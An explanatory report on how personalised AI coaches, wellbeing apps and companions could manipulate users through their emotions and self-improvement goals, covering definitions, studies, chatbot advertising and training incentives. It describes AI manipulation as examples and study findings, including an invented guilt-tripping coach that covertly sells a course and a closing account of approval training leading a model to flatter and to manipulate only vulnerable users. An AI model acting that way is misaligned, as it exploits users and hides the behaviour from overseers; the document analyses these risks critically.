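# Manipulation risk from personalised conversational AI that targets emotions and self-improvement goals

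## What is manipulation by a personalised AI, and how does it differ from help?

Conversational AI systems are programs that reply to people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. People use them for factual questions and paperwork, but also to talk about low moods, broken resolutions and plans to live differently. Companies sell products for these personal uses, such as coaching apps, wellbeing chatbots, and AI companions that act as a friend or partner. An *AI intervention* is a system or exercise designed to change how a person feels or behaves. It can range from a full AI coach to one AI-written message each morning.

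Such products typically rely on *personalisation*, in which the system changes its replies according to what it knows or infers about the individual user. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots, distinguishes this from customisation and adaptation. In customisation, users pick the settings themselves. In adaptation, a machine responds to its surroundings without keeping a lasting model of the person, as when a robot lowers its voice in a noisy room. Users know which settings they chose, but they may never learn what a system has inferred about them. *Emotional personalisation* uses the person's mood or feelings, which the user may state or the system may infer from text or voice or sense from the body. *Goal-based personalisation* uses what the person wants to achieve or become, such as a habit, a health target or an ideal self.

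These products are meant to influence people, and those who sign up for a coach usually want a push. *Persuasion* is open influence, through reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh. *Manipulation* is influence that works by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness, so that the person cannot properly weigh it. Some authors use the terms differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count manipulation as one kind of persuasion and call the legitimate kind "rational persuasion". They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. They acknowledge that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach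 may cite solid evidence on health and shame the client's body in the same session.

A *hidden aim* is an objective that the system pursues without the user having been told about it, such as promoting a product or prolonging use. *Covert marketing* is promotion that looks like impartial advice because the seller doesn't disclose the commercial interest.

### Two accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). It is hard to identify what these tactics have in common.

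On one account, manipulation differs from help because it is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence on a person's decisions through information technology, which finds and exploits weak points in how that person decides. People who know that someone wants something from them can discount the advice, resist it, or go along with it anyway. If the influence is hidden, they can't make that choice. Victims may lose money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life.

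Robert Noggle looks instead at what the influence does to the person's thinking. In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards: a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what bears on the choice. To manipulate people is to try to make their states of mind fall short of those standards. Writers often express a similar idea by saying that manipulation "bypasses" reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that phrase, taken literally, would cover little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages as popularly imagined. A guilt trip works through the victim's reasoning, by giving it something faulty to work with. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to pressure. On this view, nagging works when the target gives in against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake the manipulator has caused. Whether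 pressure works this way remains open.

The accounts differ on influence that is unfair but visible. Suppose a habit coach tells a user who wants to skip one evening's exercise, "You'd be letting us both down. I thought you were serious." The user can see what the app is trying to do, so on the first account this is not manipulation. On Noggle's it is, because one missed evening does not warrant that much guilt. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip and yields has either been coerced, because the pressure was too strong to resist, or has knowingly acted on a bad reason. That reply saves the definition, but it implies that a guilt trip is not manipulation, even though in ordinary speech it is a textbook case.

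The two accounts can also differ the other way round. Suppose the app infers that the user is wavering and, without telling her, fills her morning news digest with accurate articles on the benefits of exercise. This is manipulation on the first account because the influence is hidden. Noggle's account gives little reason to object, since her new beliefs are true, unless the articles crowd out something that matters more to her choice. A definition that covers either hidden influence or the exploitation of a weakness includes both cases, and Joel Rudinow proposed one of this form in 1978. But such a definition doesn't explain what the two have in common.

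Some defenders of the hidden-influence view count only influence that someone has hidden on purpose, but training may lead a chatbot to use guilt to keep people talking even if no developer intended it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) says that AI manipulation may result from developers' intentions, a badly specified training objective, or a design meant to hold attention. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they use a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to go along. So a company can be negligent in this way about a system that it never told to manipulate anyone.

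### Three replies to a bad night

Suppose a user tells an AI coach late one evening that she has slept badly for a month, snaps at her children in the mornings, and wants to become calmer. Here are three invented replies.

The first is, "A month of broken sleep would make anyone irritable. Since you want calmer mornings, you could try getting up at the same time every day this week, and see a doctor if the problem continues." This draws on both her mood and her goal. She can see what the advice is and why it might suit her, and she can ignore it without any penalty.

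The second reply gives the same advice and adds, "We also sell an evening relaxation course, and we earn money if you buy it. Some free courses cover much the same material." This is marketing, and she may well buy the course, but she knows who profits and can give the recommendation less weight, as she would a shop assistant's.

The third reply reads, "I worry about you. You told me how much you dislike the person you are on mornings like these. The calm mother you described wouldn't leave it another night. There's an evening course I'd want for anyone I cared about." It leaves out that the company earns the same money as before.

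All three replies use the same facts about her. The first is as kind as the third, and the second promotes the same course, so the fault cannot lie in personalisation, kindness or selling as such. The third reply has a hidden aim, which it disguises as concern. It also exploits her tiredness and shame, deepening the shame before offering the purchase as a way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar tactic as "negging". The reply then uses her own ideal as an argument for buying tonight, although nothing in her situation makes one night's delay matter. This is wrong under both accounts. She cannot weigh a commercial interest that she does not know about, and she is left with a false belief about why the course came up and more urgency than the facts support.

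The third reply has two faults, and disclosure fixes only one of them. If the company discloses its income and changes nothing else, it is still using shame to sell, so Noggle's objection still applies. If it drops the emotion but keeps its interest secret, the reply is still covert marketing, because she would take "An evening course would suit you" for impartial advice when it is an advertisement.

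The course might work, but that wouldn't make the sale any more honest. El-Sayed and colleagues separate *process harm*, the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to decide, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm, as when good arguments convince someone to eat a healthier diet and they then develop an eating disorder.

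The relationship between an influencer and the person influenced also affects whether the influence counts as manipulation. Most people accept advertising in a market, where they expect it. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that people would be as tolerant of an assistant that acts as a friend or therapist, which is how the coach in the third reply presents itself. Lawmakers have defined manipulation more narrowly.

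### What DeepMind's researchers expected in 2024

The works by El-Sayed and colleagues and by Gabriel and colleagues came largely from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and share several authors. Neither tested its predictions on users. Both based their predictions on earlier research on human persuasion, computers and robots, and mostly described what assistants "could" do.

El-Sayed and colleagues gave three reasons why chatbots might differ from older media. A chatbot can adjust its approach after each answer. Over a long exchange, it can influence a person in steps too small to notice. No human reviews most of these conversations.

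People tend to believe speakers who seem trustworthy and expert. Gabriel and colleagues expected trust to be one way AI assistants could influence users, if this effect carries over from humans. Politeness, mirroring and flattery would help build that trust, as would *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues saw some process harm in rapport itself because, in their view, AI systems have no feelings, so any display of attachment risks deceiving the user.

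Human-like cues (a name, a role such as "tutor", the word "I", a show of emotion) would add to this. In a 2015 study by Tam, human-like appeals worked particularly well on people who were seeking social connection.

A third route was adapting to the user's views. If an assistant learns that a user doubts that humans cause climate change, it may show them less information that contradicts this doubt, and so strengthen it.

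The prediction closest to the bad-sleep case was a warning by Gabriel and colleagues that assistants could exploit users' vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem, anxiety or feelings of inadequacy. They imagined a fitness assistant that its developers had trained to maximise engagement. It doesn't tell the user about the risks of excessive exercise and plays on her worries about her body, with a pop-up about staying "date ready", until she injures herself. In another version, the assistant claims to serve the user's health but hides that it also pursues engagement.

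El-Sayed and colleagues ranked six mechanisms by their risk of harm and put personalisation last. They ranked deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting and fearmongering highest, with rapport, human-likeness and the arrangement of choices in between. They reasoned that fitting honest arguments to a person can be good practice. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for a break that bear on burnout. The danger comes from combining personalisation with manipulation, because fearmongering may work better on a person whom the system knows to be anxious. An experiment that personalises only honest arguments therefore does not test the more worrying prediction, that personalisation makes manipulation more effective.

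### Persuasion knowledge

People have defences against persuasion. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, which is built around this knowledge, consumers use a sales attempt to revise their opinions of the product and the seller. *Persuasion knowledge* is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and by what means. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them. The knowledge protects people only when something brings it to mind. A banner advertisement does so at once, but advice from an AI coach that remembers the names of a user's children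 may not. Covert marketing relies on people not noticing that they are being persuaded. The theory suggests announcing the persuasive intent or teaching people to recognise it. Both remedies work only if people who recognise an attempt resist it, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a conversation, such as the second and third replies above, and compare what they do afterwards. Random assignment evens out differences in age, mood or gullibility between the groups, apart from random error, so a difference in the results suggests that the reply caused it. The versions should differ only in the feature under study. Comparing a personalised message with no message shows whether the message works, but not whether personalising it makes a difference. To test that, researchers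 need to give the second group the same message without the personal details.

Researchers usually measure effects on choices as a difference in *percentage points*. If 30 of 100 people buy the course after the third reply and 18 of 100 after the second, the difference is 12 percentage points. The same result can be stated as a relative increase of 67 per cent, which sounds much larger. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from just above zero to about 24 points. With 1,000 people in each group, it would narrow to between 8 and 16 points.

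For opinions, researchers often measure *belief shift*, the change in a person's rating of a statement from before to after a conversation. To compare results across different scales they use *Cohen's d*:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. Suppose agreement with "this course would help me" rises by 9 points out of 100 after the third reply and by 4 after the second, and the standard deviation of those changes is 20. Then d is (9 − 4)/20, or 0.25. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

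These figures measure influence, which is only part of manipulation. If the third reply sells more than the second, it has influenced people. To know whether it also manipulated them, researchers must find out what the participants noticed and what the message exploited.

The interval matters just as much for a null result, where researchers detect no difference. A narrow interval around zero is good evidence that any effect is small, while a wide one means the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to worry about.

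## How do AI systems tailor themselves to a person's emotions and goals?

A chatbot that remembers a user's worries usually runs on the same language model as everyone else's. A *large language model* is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model replies to the text it receives, called the *prompt*, which normally opens with instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The developer personalises the replies by adding facts about the user to the prompt. None of the teams discussed below trained a separate language model for each user.

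An AI system collects information about a person, condenses it into a profile, adds the profile to the prompt, and delivers the reply as text, sound or video. Somebody other than the user decides how each step works, so any step could serve interests other than the user's.

### Collecting information

The simplest way to collect personal information for tailoring is a questionnaire. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that encouraged people to get screened for bowel cancer. They first asked participants about their age, gender, education, political leanings and health, whether they lived in a city, a suburb or the country, and when they had last seen their doctor.

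Other systems keep collecting information about their users over time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026) describes Flourish, a wellbeing app that asks a short question about the user's mood and then moves to a conversation with a chatbot called Sunnie. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu et al., 2025) extends a diet chatbot that reads the food diary its users keep in a calorie-counting app.

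AI systems can estimate a person's emotions from their voice as well as their words. *InnerSelf* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice assistant designed to do this, though it had not yet been tested on users. One program extracts features of the sound while another transcribes the words. A classifier combines the two and gives each emotion a probability, so a user who says "I'm fine" in a shaky voice might still score high for anxiety. The paper reports that it works well for negative emotions such as anxiety, sadness, shame and anger. Wearable devices can also take the user's surroundings into account. *Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) presents a wearable "inner voice" that speaks unprompted when the situation seems to call for it. Heart rate and pupil size can reveal emotion too, and a later section covers their covert use.

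A seller's interest could influence what data an AI system collects. An AI sleep coach needs to record when a user goes to bed. Her income and the time of day she feels worst about herself aren't needed for the coaching, but both would be useful to someone selling her a course.

### From profile to prompt

*Survey-based personalisation* puts a person's answers into the prompt largely as given. Sehgal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each participant's answers and the text of an expert leaflet on screening. For the chatbot, they added a ten-step guide to *motivational interviewing*, a counselling style that helps people express their own reasons for change.

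*Memory-based personalisation* uses earlier conversations, which the system must store and select from. In the design by Dai and colleagues, the last 600 characters, or about two minutes of talk, stay in a buffer that the model can use directly, and older text moves to a database. Flourish also has a long-term memory. It bases its recommendations on the user's moods, circumstances and past use of the app, and summarises this record for the user in a weekly report. The company's monitoring system also tracks a mental health profile for each person.

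Suppose the woman from the previous section, who has slept badly for a month and wants to be calmer, fills in a survey. The model receives a profile she could have written herself: "Sleeps five hours. Wants to be calmer." After some weeks of conversation, a system with a memory might hold something more like "Ashamed after snapping at her children. Most discouraged late in the evening. Responds well to praise." She didn't write these notes and may not know they exist. A good coach could use them to save difficult subjects for the daytime, but a salesman could also use them to decide when to call. Unlike the survey, the memory can also wrongly record a remark from one bad night as a lasting trait.

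These trials don't show which method works better, because Sehgal and colleagues gave the same survey answers to both versions of their AI, and Cachia and colleagues compared their app with no app. A later section covers whether either kind of tailoring makes people easier to influence.

The developer's rules determine what the system keeps when it condenses the record, and a company could have it keep whatever predicts a purchase. The prompt is even easier to change, because one added sentence can give the model another aim. In the cancer-screening trial, Sehgal and colleagues told participants they would discuss a complicated topic with a neutral, non-judgmental AI, but had instructed the model to encourage screening. This was harmless, since the participants had agreed to take part in a study and screening is good for them. Still, "neutral" described the chatbot's manner better than its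 purpose, and the participants couldn't see the instructions.

### Delivering the reply

AI systems may do more than send messages. Flourish recommends activities, such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. It awards badges, counts streaks and, if the user opts in, sends daily notifications. Dai and colleagues' assistant changes its pitch, volume and speed to suit the user's emotion. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes "just-in-time" interventions, which prompt people to take an action at the moment when it might help.

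The diet chatbot responds to emotions in a fixed sequence. When a user types "I eat more because of stress", the program restates the problem and asks the user to confirm it. It then offers comfort, describes the problem more positively and asks permission to make a suggestion, such as deep breathing. If a company replaced the breathing exercise with a paid product, the sales pitch would come after the user had confirmed a weakness and received sympathy for it, so it would be well timed and perhaps effective.

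An outside interest could also influence the system at this step, through the list of things it may recommend or through features that reward use. Cachia and colleagues state that Flourish never sells users' data, and they designed it to send people towards friends and community. But a streak counter would work just as well for a company that wanted to raise its usage figures.

### Hearing one's ideal self

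*AI self-modelling* presents people with an artificial version of themselves as they would like to be. Fang, Chua and colleagues (2024) describe such a system in *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves*. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people are motivated to close the gap between who they are and who they want to be. Vividly picturing their future self seems to help, but some people find this hard, so the researchers built the system to let them hear that self instead.

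Suppose the tired mother wants to make a habit of going to bed at ten. She describes the habit, why she wants it, what makes it hard, and how success would feel. Then she types five adjectives for her ideal self, perhaps "calm, patient, rested, disciplined, warm". OpenAI's GPT-4o receives all of this and is instructed to write what a person with those traits would say to herself if the habit were already part of her identity. The text must use the template "I am a ... person" and include sighs and fillers such as "well" and "uh", so that it sounds like speech. The output might be, "Well, today was rough. But I am a calm person, and I go to bed at ten because I like who I am in the morning."

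Hume AI's software reads the text aloud with emotion, in a stock voice. ElevenLabs' software, which has cloned her voice from about a minute of recordings, then converts the stock voice into hers. The whole process takes about 30 seconds per sentence. She can adjust the result up to three times with two sliders, one for positivity and one for emotional expressiveness, each running from −3 to +3. The participants' average settings were all mildly positive, between 0.2 and 1.5, although individuals differed widely.

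The user supplies only five words and the model writes the rest, which gives another party plenty of room to influence the text. Fang and colleagues noticed some drift even without such influence. Participants often chose words about conduct, such as "disciplined" and "hardworking", but described the text they got back more in terms of feelings and encouragement. A company could steer that drift, for example by having the model add that a calm person "invests in herself", and the user would hear the line as part of her own ideal. The company would also hold a copy of her voice and could make it say anything. *AI Twin* (2026), about a language tutor that speaks in the learner's cloned voice, warns of unauthorised copying and of systems that shape how learners think their future selves should sound.

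Replies written in the first person create a further problem. Fang and colleagues point out that users notice the AI's role less when a reply sounds like their own thought. According to Friestad and Wright's model, people defend themselves when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. A voice that says "I" and sounds like the listener gives them little reason to suspect this. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites a brain-imaging study in which affirmations in a person's own voice engaged networks for thinking about the self more strongly than affirmations in another speaker's voice, though this does not show that people obey the voice.

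To test the system, Fang and colleagues randomly divided 60 American adults into three equal groups. One group only imagined what their ideal self would say, another read the AI's text, and the third read the text and heard it in a clone of their own voice. Everyone worked through a past failure and a habit they were struggling to establish. Afterwards, participants generally felt better and reported more resilience, confidence and motivation. The cloned voice did not consistently outperform the text or imagination alone, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how vivid or how close their ideal self seemed.

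This null result is weak evidence. With 20 people per group, a simple comparison reliably detects only a large difference, of around d = 0.9, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the voice. The improvement in all three groups is also hard to interpret, because everyone reflected on a problem and answered the same questions twice in about half an hour, and there was no untreated control group. The study also did not measure behaviour.

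Two secondary findings bear on manipulation, although both come from exploratory analysis of a small sample. After the exercise about failure, people who had heard the voice tended to blame their own shortcomings, such as a lack of self-confidence, while the other groups pointed more to outside causes. Across all three groups, the exercise moved people most if they were younger, less compassionate towards themselves, and further from their ideal, which are traits that someone selling self-improvement would also look for in customers.

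Fang and colleagues warned that the technology could become an "unpleasant marketing strategy", or a means of malicious manipulation that exploits people's emotions and their desire to better themselves. They thought that hearing one's own voice might make a person more susceptible, so they cautioned participants against acting blindly on the AI's replies. They did not test whether the danger was real or whether the caution helped. A later section covers how readily people follow an AI's advice.

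### Does the effect wear off?

A single session can't show what happens after the novelty wears off. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) followed people who exercised every day, holding a wall squat and doing crunches until they had to stop. In the first week, the researchers compared a cloned voice, a video and neutral instructions among 28 people, assigned to groups according to physical condition.

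The voice version closely followed the earlier system. Every day the participants stated a goal for their exercise, gave five words describing their ideal self and set the two levels, and the model wrote up to four sentences of encouragement. It produced no significant benefit. From the first day to the end of the week, the voice group improved about 24 percentage points more than the comparison group on crunches and about 47 points less on the wall squat. The confidence intervals around both figures run from clear harm to clear benefit, so the voice's true effect remains very uncertain. The interviews are more informative. Some participants found the recordings funny or distracting, and one said that once you start exercising "you basically won't think about it anymore".

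He and colleagues dropped the voice after that week and kept the video, so their four-week result applies only to the video. They filmed six fit people doing the exercises, and each participant chose one of them. Software then put the participant's face on that person's body. The four-week study began with 31 people, 18 of them from the first study. In the final week, the video group's improvement since day one was 28 percentage points greater than the comparison group's for crunches and 31 points greater for the wall squat. Both differences were statistically significant.

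The video group gained most of its lead early. Its improvement slowed in the middle of the study, and from about day 21 the two groups progressed in parallel, so the video group kept its lead. Enjoyment and the feeling of competence peaked around the end of the first week, but participants' agreement that the figure in the video represented their ideal self continued to rise. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they had adopted the video's standard as their own.

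That interpretation needs some caution because only 15 people were still active at the end. The comparison group members who stayed had enjoyed the exercise more from the start than those who left, which probably made the video look less effective than it was. A bigger problem is that the comparison group received no daily video, so the study can't show whether people did better because they saw themselves or because they watched a good demonstration before each exercise. A fairer test would be to show the comparison group the same video with the original face.

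If people adopt the standard they see, whoever picks the bodies shown has a lasting influence on what users want. The researchers picked them in this study, but in a commercial app a gym or a supplement company could do so, and the user would see only a fitter version of herself, not who chose it.

### Do AI coaching and wellbeing apps help?

The largest of the longer trials found small benefits. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to six weeks with the Flourish app or to a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week, and 43 per cent reported doing so throughout. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33, a small-to-medium effect). They also gained slightly in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell a little more than the waiting group's. Their mindfulness and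 general wellbeing stayed steady, while the waiting group's declined.

The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work. The researchers attribute this to light use and a sample of students who were not patients. Many of the positive results only just reached statistical significance, and with so many outcomes measured, a few may be due to chance. The comparison with a waiting list is another weakness, because students who receive a new app and know it should cheer them up may report feeling better whatever it contains, as the paper acknowledges.

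Three of the trial's six authors have financial ties to Flourish Science, the company that makes the app. Two of them, including the lead author, work for the company and sit on its board, and the third advises it and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflict of interest. The disclosures say that nobody received payment for administering the study or writing the paper, but they name no funder. The team did register its hypotheses in advance and publish its data and code.

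Li and colleagues designed a more demanding comparison, with public funding from the European Union and the German state of Hesse. For seven weeks, 81 people used one of three versions of the diet chatbot, all of which gave personal feedback based on the food diary. The basic version used fixed templates, the second had a language model reword them, and the full version added the emotional counselling described above. In an earlier test, raters preferred about 65 per cent of the reworded messages to the templates.

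Despite that preference, the researchers found no consistent benefit for diet, mood or engagement. Two of the 33 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. People with the full version used the chatbot on more days than those with the basic one, but the full version also offered counselling every Friday. Some users called the advice generic or unhelpful.

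The trial does not show what a better system could do. The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, because it had to answer quickly on limited hardware, and the counselling did not use the food diary. The trial therefore tested comforting words more than well-informed personal advice. A similar chatbot might also succeed in selling people something even though this one failed to change their diets, because buying a course takes much less effort than weeks of eating differently.

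Sehgal and colleagues tested whether conversation itself adds anything. They randomly assigned 915 adults aged 45 to 75, none of whom reported having been screened for bowel cancer, to read an unrelated story, the expert leaflet or a single personalised message from GPT-4.1, or to talk to the motivational-interviewing chatbot. All participants then rated how likely they were to get screened within a year, from 0 to 100. The University of Pennsylvania and the US National Institutes of Health funded the study.

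Both AI versions raised the intention to take a stool test by about 13 points compared with the story, and the leaflet raised it by 7.5. The AI versions did no better than the leaflet for colonoscopy, which is more invasive. The chatbot did not significantly outperform the single message, although people spent an average of three minutes longer with it. For the stool test, the 90 per cent confidence interval ran from a 3-point disadvantage to a 5-point advantage for the chatbot. A large benefit from conversation is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the interval was slightly too wide to call the two equivalent.

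The chatbot may not have been a very good motivational interviewer, and a more skilful conversation might have achieved more. It gave information in 65 per cent of its turns, asked about feelings in 22 per cent, and invited people to consider another perspective in about 1 per cent. The trial also measured only people's intentions and did not record whether anyone went for screening. In an English study that Sehgal and colleagues cite, about 80 per cent of 922 people who intended to have a related bowel examination attended it.

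## Where would a hidden aim come from?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave five leading language models a hidden aim by instructing them to steer shoppers towards certain e-books. Many shoppers chose those books, as a later section describes. Companies have reason to try something similar, since advertisers pay for influence and subscribers who stay interested keep paying. A chatbot may also acquire an aim nobody chose if its developers train it on what users like to hear.

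### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI has since changed course, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) links to internal documents projecting a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By late August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

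ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and OpenAI was extending ads to 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, although those on the more expensive plans see no ads.

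The ads usually appear below ChatGPT's replies, with a label. OpenAI explains in its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that it chooses them with a system separate from the model that writes the replies. The ad system considers the "context and intent" of the current conversation. If the user has turned on ad personalisation, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory, and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers.

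OpenAI uses what people write in their chats to target ads. It says advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals such as views and clicks. Users can switch off personalisation, but the current chat still affects which ads they see. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that uses the current question, rough location and device but does not use ChatGPT's memory, "at least not yet".

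Before the test began, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent in the app. It also shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

These exclusions cover topics, but a person's mood can come up in a conversation about any topic. Suppose the tired mother from the earlier example tells ChatGPT about her month of bad sleep and asks which mattress to buy. Whether she sees a mattress ad could depend on whether OpenAI's software classifies the conversation as health or shopping.

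OpenAI appears to have loosened some of its rules for ads in ChatGPT. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it said in February that it would show the most relevant ad first, but by October it was also weighing advertisers' bids. In February it kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health", but its later wording is "personal health", and it says some health and finance companies may advertise if they meet its criteria.

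OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand advertising as its safeguards matured. According to Communicate, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig warned in *The New York Times* that the pressure for revenue could erode early safeguards, and compared OpenAI's position with Facebook's history. The changes so far are modest, and OpenAI still promises that ads do not influence answers.

In March the company reported, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Even precise figures would be weak evidence about covert influence, because people who haven't noticed it have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

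In September OpenAI began testing ads that users can talk to, announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, some American users can start a labelled conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", a chatbot that a business pays for. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is separate from ChatGPT's answers. The user therefore knows who profits, as in the second reply to the bad night. But if she mentioned feeling ashamed of her mornings, a sponsored agent could still use that to sell her something.

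### Ads in other assistants

ChatGPT was not the first assistant to carry ads. Microsoft had them in Bing Chat from February 2023, according to a timeline by marketing writer Ungureanu. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* (2026) notes that Google is experimenting with chatbot ads too. Google also announced business agents before OpenAI did, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*.

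In October 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts in their feeds. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. Users may find this targeting harder to notice than an ad below the assistant's reply, since the ad can appear days later in another app.

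Anthropic took the opposite position, announcing in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It also ran Super Bowl commercials making fun of ads in chatbots.

Neither these announcements nor the reporting on them shows that a major company takes money to change its assistant's answers. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that none does because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. If a small coaching app added "recommend our evening course" to its prompt, that would be at least as hard to detect, and fewer journalists would be looking for it.

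### Keeping people talking

A company without advertisers still has an interest in what its users do. Suppose a coaching app costs $10 a month, and each month a tenth of its subscribers cancel. The average subscriber then stays for 1/0.10 = 10 months and pays $100. If the company halves cancellations to 5 per cent, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200. If the app is a sleep coach, a mother who sleeps well after six weeks may cancel, so the company earns more if she keeps feeling that she needs the app.

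A company that charges a flat subscription fee profits most from subscribers who pay every month and say little, because each reply costs money to compute. But the company has to wait months to learn who will renew, so in the meantime it may use a quicker measure, such as daily use. A team with a target for daily use might then discover that people stay longer when the coach sounds hurt that they are leaving. Some companion apps do try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, as a later section describes.

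Ads make the incentive to prolong conversations more direct, since every extra reply is another place to show an ad. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses this problem, but users can't check whether the company keeps it.

Companion apps have the most to gain from attachment. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that these products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. Users may become deeply attached to a companion that promises closeness, but the product rules out a reciprocal relationship. Their argument about what the business rewards is theoretical, and they don't measure how many apps work this way.

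Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a UK workshop where 13 specialists from universities, regulators, think tanks, charities and companies shared this concern. The risks they identified included the exploitation of emotional data and a gradual loss of autonomy. These risks build up over a long relationship, so a single safety test before release could miss them. The participants rarely disagreed, but the organisers acknowledge that most worked on AI safety or critical theory and few were building AI products.

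The incentive doesn't determine what a company builds. The makers of Flourish, the wellbeing app in the previous section, say they designed it to send people towards friends and community. An app that nags may also drive customers away. We lack public information about which measures coaching and companion companies use to judge a new version of their product.

### How a model learns to flatter

Developers often train chatbots on human approval, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People score the chatbot's replies, or a second model predicts the scores they would give. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

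Suppose the mother writes, "I stayed up until one again, but I deserved an evening to myself, didn't I?" The model could sympathise but say that late nights are probably making her mornings worse, or it could say only that she was right to put herself first. If 60 out of 100 users approve of the first reply and 75 approve of the second, training will favour the second. Nobody told the model to flatter her, but the scores measured only how users felt about the reply, not how they slept.

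The same process can teach a model to treat people differently. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable to a manipulative reply, and 90 per cent of them approve of it. Only 10 per cent of other users do, while an honest reply wins approval from 60 per cent of everyone. Manipulating all users would earn an average approval of 11.6 per cent, far worse than honesty. But suppose the model manipulates only the vulnerable users and is honest with the rest:

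0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 60 = 60.6

This scores slightly higher than honesty, at 60.6 per cent, so training can favour it, provided the model can distinguish the two groups. Personalisation gives the model the information to do that. The company might not notice, because its average score has risen by less than one point.

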